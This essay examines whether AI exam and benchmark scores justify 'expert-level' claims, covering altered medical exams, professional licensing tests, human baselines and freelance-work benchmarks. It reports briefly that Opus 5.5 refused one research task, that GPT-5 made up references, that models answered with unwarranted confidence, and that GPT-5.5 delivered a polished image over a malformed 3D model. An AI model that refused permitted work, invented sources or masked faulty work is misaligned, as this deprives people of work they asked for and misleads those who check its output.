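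The same problem arises when researchers look for general abilities behind many benchmarks at once. Psychologists do this for people with factor models, which infer a few hidden abilities from which test scores rise and fall together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis (Kearns, 2025), applied such a model to results from a public leaderboard. The dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for the size of the AI models. Bigger models do better at almost everything, so their scores rise together whatever the tests were supposed to measure. Kearns proposed an alternative in which size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores with some measurement error. It fitted the data better than the model borrowed from psychology, and it predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws, which forecast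 performance from size. This suggests that researchers can measure construct validity in AI, though it doesn't validate any professional exam.

### Changing the questions

Changing the exam can also show what a score depends on. Someone who understands a medical case should still understand it after an examiner rewrites the answer options. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark drawn from the US medical licensing exam, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice in 68 of them. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% on the original questions to 83.8% on the altered ones, and OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 95.6% to 79.4%. Llama 3.3, which doesn't reason at length before answering, fell from 80.9% to 42.6%.

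The study tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 on a small sample of 68 questions, with no human comparison. Doctors may also find "none of the others" questions harder. Without knowing how much harder, we can't tell whether the models' scores fell for a reason specific to AI or because the exam became more difficult for everyone.

A larger study has the same gap. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, altered questions from exams for Polish doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians. Some versions required the model to pick every correct statement, with no credit for a partly correct set. Others replaced the right answer with "None of the answers is correct". The best of 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, lost about 28 percentage points on the English exams and 31 on the Polish ones. The researchers did not test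 flagship commercial models such as Claude or GPT-5.

One small medical model, MediPhi, scored higher on the altered Polish exams than on the originals. The researchers found that it tended to choose "None of the answers is correct", which the alteration had made the right answer. So altered tests can have construct validity problems too.

The models showed little sign of having memorised the Polish exams. If memorisation explained the original scores, the 2015 papers should have been much more familiar to the models than the 2026 papers, but they weren't. The models seem to have exploited the multiple-choice format, for instance by eliminating implausible options.

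Results for newer and stronger models vary widely. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) removed the answer options from 2,576 medical questions and asked twelve models to write their own answers. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The models ranged from small ones that a hospital could run on its own computers to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026. Every model lost roughly 24 percentage points or more. The two that lost most were Google's MedGemma models, which specialise in medicine.

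Nananukul and Kejriwal also looked for memorised questions by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four. They may have worked some of these out from distinctive options, but even if they had memorised them all, memory would not explain most of their scores. Every model correctly answered between 56% and 71% of the questions without being able to reconstruct them. Familiarity did help, raising scores by an average of 7.4 points when the options were shown and 14.5 when they were not.

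By contrast, *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* reports that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell only from 90.7% to 88.9% when the options were removed, a difference that chance could explain. Most of its errors were answers that a clinician might reasonably have given. This may help explain the much larger fall in the other study. Without a list of options, a question about the best next step can have several defensible answers, but an answer key usually contains only one.

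The closest recent counterpart to Bedi's experiment is *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), which used 100 MedQA questions. GPT-5.5 got 94% of the intact questions right. When the researchers removed the correct option, GPT-5.5 gave an inappropriately confident answer 12% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 6% of the time. When they removed necessary context instead, the rates were 17% for GPT-5.5 and 15% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These rates aren't directly comparable with Bedi's accuracy figures, but they make it hard to argue that today's leading models merely match patterns in the options. They also show that a model with a high score will sometimes answer when it should decline to.

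Outside medicine, eight models of 2026, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, averaged 88.7% on a set of science tasks and 83.2% after researchers altered the tasks, according to *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026). In programming, *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether models could predict what short programs would do. GPT-5.2 scored 99% on the original inputs, but its score fell by about a fifth when the inputs changed, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose slightly. Both models did very well on the original inputs, so nobody could have told from those scores which one would do worse on the changed inputs.

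### Four professional exams

In Poland, an official jury has marked AI systems on the same exam as human candidates. The National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and its candidates need a law degree, a further professional qualification and at least five years' experience. For *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 qualifying exam to three models after the human candidates had sat it. The researchers hadn't seen the questions beforehand, kept to the same time limits and submitted the models' answers uncorrected. But they gave the models software for searching statutes and past rulings, which the human candidates didn't have.

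The first part was a knowledge test of 50 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, scored 70%. Claude Sonnet 4 submitted only 30 answers, 20 of them correct, because of limits on how quickly the researchers could query it. In the second part, the models had to write a reasoned judgment on a case, with a pass mark of 50 out of 100. GPT-4.1 got 37, Claude got 30 and Bielik got 8. The jury gave all three zero points for their use of legal provisions, a category that included citing the right articles and interpreting them correctly.

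Bielik was only four points behind GPT-4.1 on the knowledge test but 29 behind on the written judgment. One would expect experienced lawyers' marks on the two parts to correlate much more closely, although the study doesn't report the human candidates' marks. GPT-4.1's judgment was polished enough to impress the jury at first, but the judges remarked that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The researchers also asked another model, GPT-4o, to mark the three judgments by the same criteria, and it awarded 88, 90 and 85.

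The legal questions in the preliminary paper of the European exam for patent attorneys ask whether statements are true or false, so a score on them doesn't measure the reasoning that clients pay for. *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations* (Khera, Alamian and colleagues, 2025) tested models from December 2023 to January 2025 on these questions. The best, OpenAI's o1, was right 82% of the time, short of the 90% that the researchers took as the professional standard. The smallest Llama model was close to guessing. Patent professionals who read the models' explanations cared more about clarity and legal reasoning than about whether the final answer was correct.

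An experiment with the Japanese bar exam shows how much a score can depend on familiarity with the exam. In *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination*, Shin (2026) gave GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, the multiple-choice part of the 2024 exam. The model averaged 67 out of 175, and the pass mark was 93. Many questions require a judgment on several statements at once, and one mistake can lose all the points for the question. Shin then trained the model on papers from the previous five years, in their original format, and had it check each answer before submitting it. Its average rose to 94.7. When Shin instead trained the model on a much larger collection of legal statements, each marked true or false, it scored 64 without the checking step, slightly below its original average.

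Shin suggests that the successful training drew out legal knowledge the model already had. If so, the first score understated that knowledge, and a poor exam result can be as misleading as a good one. Human candidates also practise on past papers, but a person who moved from a clear fail to a pass would normally have learned some law on the way, while the model may have learned mainly how to sit the exam. Shin didn't test the essay part, and warns that the result does not qualify the model as a lawyer.

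The exam for American nuclear reactor operators gave a similar result. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, tested Gemma 4 31B on 14 past papers in engineering fundamentals, each with a pass mark of 80%. They chose a fairly small model because a power plant could run it on a single workstation with no network connection, so the study doesn't show how the strongest systems would have scored. The model passed none of the papers at first. After it was trained on 3,577 official practice questions with worked explanations and given reference handbooks to search, it passed eight.

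The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the operators, took 40 of the 50 questions in each fundamentals exam directly from a public question bank. Hwang and colleagues removed those questions from the training material, but human candidates were free to study them. The NRC can probably tolerate some memorisation because a license also requires a written exam about the particular plant and an operating test. Anyone who called an AI "operator-level" because it passed the fundamentals exam would be relying on that exam alone.

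### What a fresh exam can show

Most of these exam results are already old, and newer AI systems have often passed exams that earlier ones failed. *Beyond the Pass Mark* reports that in 2023, ChatGPT answered 38% of questions correctly on Japan's national medical exam, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot 78%. Two years later, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 all scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from the same exam, according to *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*. *Performance of Reasoning and Comparator Large Language Models on Nephrology Multiple-choice Questions* reports that GPT-4o got 69.9% and GPT-5 got 87.6% on the same 209 questions for kidney specialists. A current system might therefore pass the Polish judgment that GPT-4.1 failed.

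A good reply to the whole argument from measurement invariance is that an exam can also measure an ability directly, rather than serve as a clue to some other skill as it does in the worked example. If a hospital wants to know whether a system can answer questions about drug interactions, it can write two hundred new ones and count the correct answers. The hospital doesn't need to know what else human pharmacists who answer such questions can usually do. Because the questions are new, the system can't have memorised the answers, and a large and varied enough set shows whether it can handle others of the same kind.

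This reply is right as far as it goes, and it preserves the exam claim, that a model passed a test professionals take. It also supports the score claim, that a model outscored credential holders, provided that the questions were new and the comparison with people was fair. But it gives up the inference that made the exam useful for licensing people, that those who have the tested skills also have the untested ones. Without that inference, an examiner has to test the other skills separately. The written judgment in Poland did some of that, because drafting judgments is a large part of the job. A pass there would have supported the work claim in a way that a perfect score on the knowledge test could not.

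Passing an exam gives the least support to the claim that an AI can be trusted. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 did as well as senior trainees, or better, on a 2024 exam for orthopaedic surgeons. But a third of the references it gave were made up or misrepresented their source, including some that accompanied correct answers and otherwise sound reasoning. A supervisor might reasonably assume that a trainee with the same mark doesn't invent references, but somebody had to check GPT-5's.

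## Who are the people an AI is compared with?

An AI's score can be "above expert level" only if some experts have answered the same questions. Somebody chose those experts and decided how long they had, what they could look up, and how much incentive they had to try hard. Different choices would have produced a different human score, and sometimes would have changed whether the AI or the experts scored higher.

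### The experts behind "PhD-level"

OpenAI based its "PhD-level" claim for o1 on GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. David Rein and seven colleagues designed it so that people couldn't simply look up the answers online. Specialists wrote the questions, and two other specialists in the same field tried to answer each one. Skilled people from other fields also tried, with web access and more than half an hour per question on average, as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes. The specialists, who had or were working towards a PhD in the subject, got about 65% right, and the outsiders about 34%. Guessing among four options would get 25%, so general scientific training and half an hour of searching added only about nine points.

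A score of 65% seems low for people answering questions in their own subject. One reason is that a PhD covers a small part of a subject. A post on the blog From the New World argues that GPQA tests "highly specific domain expertise" and not general reasoning, because its creators designed the questions to be too hard for generalists. A commenter there with a PhD in organic chemistry praised one question but suspected that most organic chemists with PhDs would never have reached the answer, 16, without writing out every pair of mirror-image molecules, "and maybe not even then".

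The other reason is that Rein and colleagues wanted very hard questions. They found that many of the specialists' errors were mistakes on a difficult problem, not disagreements about the right answer. After allowing conservatively for such mistakes, they put expert agreement at 74%. The specialists would presumably have scored far higher on an undergraduate final exam, so the 65% doesn't measure how much of their science they know.

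GPQA also compares one model with many people, each answering in a single field. Suppose a physicist took the whole test, got 65% in physics, and did no better than other non-experts in biology and chemistry. If the three subjects counted equally, her total would be about 44%. A model that scored 65% in all three would be well ahead of her overall but only match her in physics. The overall comparison should matter to someone who wants help with many subjects, but a physics laboratory should look at the physics scores.

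OpenAI tested o1 on GPQA Diamond, a harder selection of 198 questions. Most outsiders got these questions wrong and, according to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), both specialists had to get them right. Because Rein and colleagues used the original specialists' answers to pick the questions, those answers can't provide a fair baseline. OpenAI instead recruited PhD holders, who scored just under 70%, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. The model scored about 78%.

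Physics accounted for that lead. In biology, o1 was about level with the experts' overall average, and in chemistry it was below it. OpenAI did not break down the experts' scores by subject, so we can't tell whether o1, the first "PhD-level" model, did better than the chemists. OpenAI also did not state in its announcement how many experts took part, how long they had, or whether they could use the web.

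### Near the top of the scale

By late 2026, these details no longer affect whether models or experts score higher. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, ranks GPT-6 Astra first in its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* with 96.3%. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scores 95.3%. Even if OpenAI's experts were tired and poorly paid, it's hard to believe that better conditions would have raised their score by 26 points.

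The published AI scores are also fairly dependable. The research organisation Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond itself on one leading model from each of eight developers, released between 2023 and 2025, and found no significant difference from the published scores. The human scores are used less carefully. Artificial Analysis introduces its Diamond scores with figures of 65% for experts and 34% for outsiders, but those come from the wider set of GPQA questions, so subtracting 65 from a Diamond score of 96.3 compares results on two different sets of questions.

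We can't learn much more from GPQA at this level. Another ranking, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, is now an archive because the company no longer runs the benchmark on new models. In its September 2026 table, the top three models were within 0.75 points of each other, or about one and a half questions out of 198.

A model that scores 96.3% gets about seven questions wrong, but some of those may be errors in the answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* flagged six of 165 Diamond questions on which weaker models answered almost at random while stronger ones converged on an answer that the key marks as wrong. Those answers may just be tempting, as Rein and colleagues intended, and the audit treated the key as correct. But if the key is wrong on even a few of those questions, a model could get a perfect score only by answering them incorrectly.

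Saturation therefore makes the claim about scores safer but less useful. Leading models do outscore PhD holders on these questions, but so many do that this is little help in choosing one. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated" and declared its entire approach obsolete: text-only questions, easy grading, and tasks that experts can do in a few hours but AI can't. It recommends, as one replacement, giving AI systems problems that people have tried and failed to solve. Every PhD holder scores zero on those problems, so "PhD-level" is meaningless as a description of performance on them.

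### GPT-4 and the top 10%

OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on the bar exam had a different problem. OpenAI described its percentiles as conservative and cited official score distributions for most exams, but *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that the company cited no source for the bar exam. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The researchers who ran GPT-4's simulated exam had mentioned a chart from "a recent exam administration" in a footnote to an early draft.

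Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, found that GPT-4's claimed rank, around the 90th percentile on the bar exam, matched a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois. That chart put a score of 300 out of 400 at the 90th percentile, and GPT-4 had scored 298. But most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and repeat candidates score much lower than first-timers. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 candidates were repeaters and 284 were first-timers. On an Illinois chart for a July exam, GPT-4's score was at about the 68th percentile.

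July isn't ideal either, since about 23% of July candidates nationally are repeaters. So Martínez estimated GPT-4's rank among first-timers, and then among first-timers who passed. He had to assume that scores followed a bell curve, with an average taken from official data. For the second group, he removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark.

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
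|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(His abstract gives 48th instead of 45th for the last group, which is what his own conversion table shows for a score of 300.)

Every row describes the same answers by the same model. "Top 10% of test takers" was roughly true when the comparison was with people who sat the exam in February, but few readers would have guessed that was the comparison group. Forbes reported in a launch-day headline that GPT-4 beat "90% of lawyers trying to pass the bar".

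Martínez thinks the fairest comparison is with first-time test-takers, or with those who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. But among those who passed, a candidate who scores exactly 270, the pass mark, ranks at the bottom despite having qualified as a lawyer. Martínez removed essay scores below 135, so GPT-4's score of 140 was bound to rank near the bottom. GPT-4's 15th-percentile ranking is good evidence that most new lawyers wrote better essays, but it doesn't show that its essays were below the standard for admission.

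The essay score is also the least certain part of the result. Official graders train for the job, follow a detailed rubric, and practise on the same essays until their marks agree. The lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays compared them with sample "good" answers from Maryland, whose marks are unknown, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. Independent lawyers later graded blinded samples and gave marks as high or higher, but apparently also without a rubric. Martínez estimates that if the true essay score were nine points lower, it would be at the 24th percentile of first-time test-takers instead of the 42nd.

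He easily reproduced the multiple-choice score, but it too depended on how GPT-4 was prompted. With almost no instructions, GPT-4 answered 70.9% of the questions correctly, which would put it at the 70th percentile of July candidates. With carefully written instructions and several worked examples, it got 79.5%, or the 95th percentile.

The bar exam is pass or fail, so human candidates had little reason to aim for the 95th percentile. A sensible candidate studies only enough to pass comfortably. Alexander (2024) reports in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* that Martínez compared the exam to a military fitness test that requires a seven-minute mile. Someone who trains to meet that standard may be able to run much faster. High percentiles on such an exam partly reflect how hard people tried, and a model needs no motivation, so its percentile overstates its ability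 relative to theirs.

VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion. Their main claim, that GPT-4 passed, was well supported. It had scored 28 points above the usual pass mark, and Martínez agreed that only wildly inaccurate essay marks could have turned that into a fail. GPT-4 is long out of date, and its successors do better on legal exams, but their percentiles would still depend on the comparison group.

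### Changing only the conditions

In both cases, several things differ at once, so it's hard to tell how much the testing conditions alone matter. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolated their effect for questions about images, such as whether a caption matches a photograph. The study used 960 questions from ten benchmarks and recruited 153 people. In the hardest condition, participants saw the image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards. In the easiest, they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked.

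Participants got 66.9% right in the hardest condition and 81.0% in the easiest. Of the 20 AI models that Kang and colleagues tested on the same questions, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse, but six beat the people who had time. So seven models were above or below human level depending on how much time the people had.

An 80-millisecond glimpse is an unfair test of human ability, but published baselines may be fairer. On one benchmark, which asks about small details in large images, the published human score is almost 99%, while Kang's participants scored 60.6% with unlimited time. Many of them may have been unable to make out the details because they couldn't enlarge the image. Readers usually can't check how fair a baseline is. Kang and colleagues looked at 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of this kind and found that 52 had no human baseline, another 28 gave a human score without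 the number of people behind it, and only one mentioned a time limit.

### What a baseline should state

Text benchmarks are no better documented. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 146 papers included a comparison with human performance and 305 did not. This matters because researchers conventionally treat a problem as "solved" once an AI working alone beats the human baseline. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) points out this convention and argues for measuring how well people and AI do together instead. That is often closer to how people use these systems, but even more expensive to test.

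*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, a 2025 position paper by Kevin Wei and colleagues, makes the most thorough case for better baselines. They used research on measurement and AI evaluation to write a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines, then applied it to 115 existing ones. They concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support the "superhuman" claims that companies and researchers base on them. They noted, for example, that a developer may claim a score "above human average" without defining which humans, or how expert they were.

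McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite that finding and propose a shorter list for one area, tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They ask developers to describe:

- who the people were and how the developer recruited them
- how well they did, and how their test differed from the AI's
- how the developer got them to perform at their best.

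A developer with no human baseline should explain why not, and offer some other point of comparison.

Which people to test depends on the claim, so none of these lists can settle it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, given the same instructions and tools as the AI. That is a sensible baseline for "human-level", but it would be a very low bar for "expert-level" on GPQA, where even skilled scientists from other fields score only slightly above chance.

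Experts are expensive and busy, so it is largely fair to say that these standards are too demanding for GPQA and that a rough baseline is better than none. Without any human scores, nobody would know whether 78% was brilliant or poor, and the 34% from outsiders is good evidence that web searches aren't enough. A rough baseline is also adequate when the gap between AI and experts is as large as it is today. It is much less helpful when the gap is eight points, as it was for o1, because the baseline can be off by more than that.

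The bar exam is the stronger counterexample because including the human baseline did more harm than omitting it would have. OpenAI could have written that GPT-4 scored 298 and that most states using the exam require 270. That statement needs no percentile and would have withstood scrutiny.

To be informative, a human comparison should at least state how many people took part, what qualified them, whether they worked in their own field, how long they had, what they could look up, and what they stood to gain from a high score. It should also give their average score, how much their scores varied, and how many attempts the AI got. Most of this fits into a sentence or two. For GPT-4's bar exam result, the comparison could have read, "GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, where 270 is the usual pass mark. It did better than roughly 62% of first-time candidates, most of whom were only trying to pass, but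 worse than most of them on the essays, which we graded without the official rubric."

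## Do high scores carry over to professional work?

A fair human baseline can support the claim that an AI answers questions better than experts. Whether it also does their work as well is a separate question, and the evidence varies widely with the kind of work. In mathematics and physics, "PhD-level" is now an understatement. On paid freelance projects, the best AI tested by July 2026 still fell short of the human professional about five times out of six.

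### Where "PhD-level" is too modest

A PhD student in mathematics has to prove something new, but it is usually small. In 2026 AI systems proved things that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for decades. In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results that each solved a long-standing open problem or made substantial progress on one. In September another internal model settled the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the standard equations for moving fluids can break down. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a million dollars each, and people had solved only one of them before, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims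 blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

How much people contributed varies. Alpöge, the mathematician who announced the Riemann proof, says he steered the search himself. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began in a simpler area and then moved to one where he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude made a key suggestion towards the end. Claude's role sounds more like that of a fellow mathematician than that of a student following instructions. At the other extreme, people with no formal mathematical training have prompted AI agents that went on to solve open problems.

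A computer can confirm that each step of a proof is correct without explaining why the result is true. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) singled out an October proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis because human experts had worked through and explained it, unlike other recent AI proofs. A doctoral candidate has to explain their own work to a committee. So an AI can now produce mathematics far beyond what a PhD requires and still leave other people to do the explaining that every PhD student must do.

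Physicists have tested AI on more routine research. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for the hardest problems they could think of in their own areas, with answers that were unpublished and impossible to guess. They collected 50 problems, on subjects from black holes to fluid flow. Many contributors took a calculation from a recent paper and changed it, for instance from five dimensions to four. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, but Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the set.

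OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of under $3 each. It had no human hints but could search the web and write its own programs. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Both models solved 46 with web search switched off, so they have evidently memorized a good deal of the physics literature. Chandra and colleagues ran each model only once in each condition, so a difference of three problems could be luck.

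The contributors at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but then found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once they corrected these errors, those answers all proved to be right. Astra failed only one problem, which gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. No other model solved that problem either.

Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems because they require applying known techniques to a new case. Supervisors often assign them to students who are starting research. But a physicist reaches a concrete calculation only late in a project, after settling on a theory, finding a question worth asking about it, and making that question computable. In the researchers' experience, AI agents were not good at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original proved too hard. When asked for new problems, the agents tended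 to focus on details that a person might find dull. The researchers had no measurements to support these impressions, and they acknowledge that other physicists may have had different experiences.

### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured some of this judgement by comparing AI models with human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research, in areas such as selecting training data and making models resist malicious prompts. The model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI agent, the same one for everybody, wrote the code and reported the results, so good programmers had no advantage. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computing on a single powerful chip.

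Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid them to read up on the subject first. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the human baseline. This design avoids many of the complaints about human baselines, although the experts weren't allowed to use AI to plan their experiments, as many researchers now would.

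The main score measures efficiency. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a result and a model needed 20, the model would score 2. Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's attempt. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight problems and Opus 5.5 refused to work on one. Even the bottom of that range is better than the best expert.

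However, the problems had clearer goals and faster feedback than most research. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half. Four problems are too few to rule out chance, and no human tried them without the rule.

The models were also worse than the strongest experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky result. Those experts first repeated the same experiment to measure how much the results varied, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

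None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. The result therefore doesn't show that novelty separates AI from human researchers. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough for anyone to invent much. The study also does not measure how well AI chooses a problem, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose all eight problems themselves.

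### From single problems to finished work

Most professionals are paid for reports, designs and advice. OpenAI built a benchmark called GDPval to test whether AI can produce them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on their own work. For example, an account manager might have to prepare a price quote for a customer, or a private investigator might have to write a report on an insurance claim. The full set has 1,320 tasks, which take a professional about seven hours each on average.

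To score a model, experts in an occupation compare its work with that of another professional in the same occupation, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or declare a tie. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that by February 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had won 60% of these comparisons and tied another 14%.

More recent figures come from an adapted version that ranks AI models against each other. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on a scale borrowed from chess. A gap of that size usually means the older model would win about 56% of their direct comparisons. Astra also took far fewer steps per task, 24 against 45, so it may have been doing less work. But Astra got 49 of the 50 physics problems right, and a buyer who knew only that result would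 hardly have expected it to do worse than its predecessor on office tasks.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name that uses work clients had already paid for. Its 240 projects come from the freelance platform Upwork and were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. They include 3D models, architectural drawings, animations, music and web applications, and took the freelancers 29 hours on average. The AI gets the client's brief and files and has to produce everything the freelancer delivered.

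Three people then judge whether a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's, and the majority decides. Scale Labs, which runs these evaluations, reports 94.4% agreement between the judges. An AI's "automation rate" is the share of projects on which it succeeds. The best system scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the July 2026 results as 15.8%, or about 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the increase came from better software and larger budgets for the AI. The July results predate GPT-6 Astra and the latest Claude models, which may well do better.

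### Why the two benchmarks disagree

GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals on 71% of GDPval tasks at its highest reasoning setting, but did so on only 2.5% of the freelance projects. Anyone who saw only one of these figures would badly misjudge how much work the model could do.

The scoring explains little of the difference, since both percentages count how often human judges found the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The freelance projects took people about four times as long, but length may not explain the difference either, because within the Remote Labor Index the AI systems did no worse on longer projects than on shorter ones. They could finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, yet they failed at things a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game.

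The kind of work probably matters most. GDPval tasks mainly involve producing text, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle well. The freelance projects mostly have to look or sound right, and making them requires operating design software. In early tests, the models also had only an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software, so the first scores probably understated what the models could do.

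In one job from the July results, an AI model came close but still failed. The client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a different stone, plus realistic images of it. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone looked crude on closer inspection. On another project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the actual 3D model was malformed, which a client would discover only by opening it.

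AI judges often miss such faults. An automated judge tested by the Center for AI Safety rated GPT-5.5 successful on 17.9% of the projects, while human judges put the figure at 6.25%. The automated judge had matched human judges on the older models used to calibrate it. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so automated judges may be reliable for ranking models even when they misjudge success rates.

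Neither benchmark comes close to testing a whole job. The AI receives complete instructions, works alone and hands in one final version. A human designer would normally ask the client what they wanted, show them a draft and revise it. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even AI with very high scores will change how professionals work more than it replaces them, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

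A win rate also counts every loss the same. An employer could accept a model that lost 26% of comparisons because its slides were slightly dull. But if some of those losses came from invented figures in a price quote to a customer, someone would have to check all of the model's work, which might take most of the time it had saved.

### When people use the model

In these tests the model usually gets its information from a specialist, who knows which details matter, as members of the public often don't. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) gave 1,298 adults in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what they should do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever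 source they liked, such as a search engine.

The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right course of action 56.3% of the time when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. People who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

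| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The models had the medical knowledge, but much of it didn't reach the users. Users left out important details, and when a model suggested the right condition, they didn't always pick it out from the other suggestions. Doctors learn to ask about symptoms a patient forgot to mention and to make sure the patient has understood what to do. An exam question tests neither skill, because it already includes the details that matter.

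All three models date from 2024, and today's models may well ask better questions, though a more recent simulation gives some reason to doubt it. *MentalHospital* (2026) simulates psychiatric consultations, in which the model has to find out what is wrong by interviewing a patient. It reports that medical trainees scored 27 percentage points higher on objective measures than Baichuan-M2, the strongest of the specialised medical models, and that experts scored 37 points higher.

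The best AI models were rated higher than the experts on empathy, diagnostic rigour and choice of treatment, but the experts were rated better at interviewing and slightly better at writing notes. This largely contradicts the popular idea that AI will supply the knowledge and people the sympathy. However, the patients were simulated, and there were only eight experts.

The same question arises for hands-on work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people to do biology tasks in a real laboratory, either with help from AI models or with only the internet. The participants were beginners, averaging about 4.5 out of 30 on a scale of laboratory experience. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

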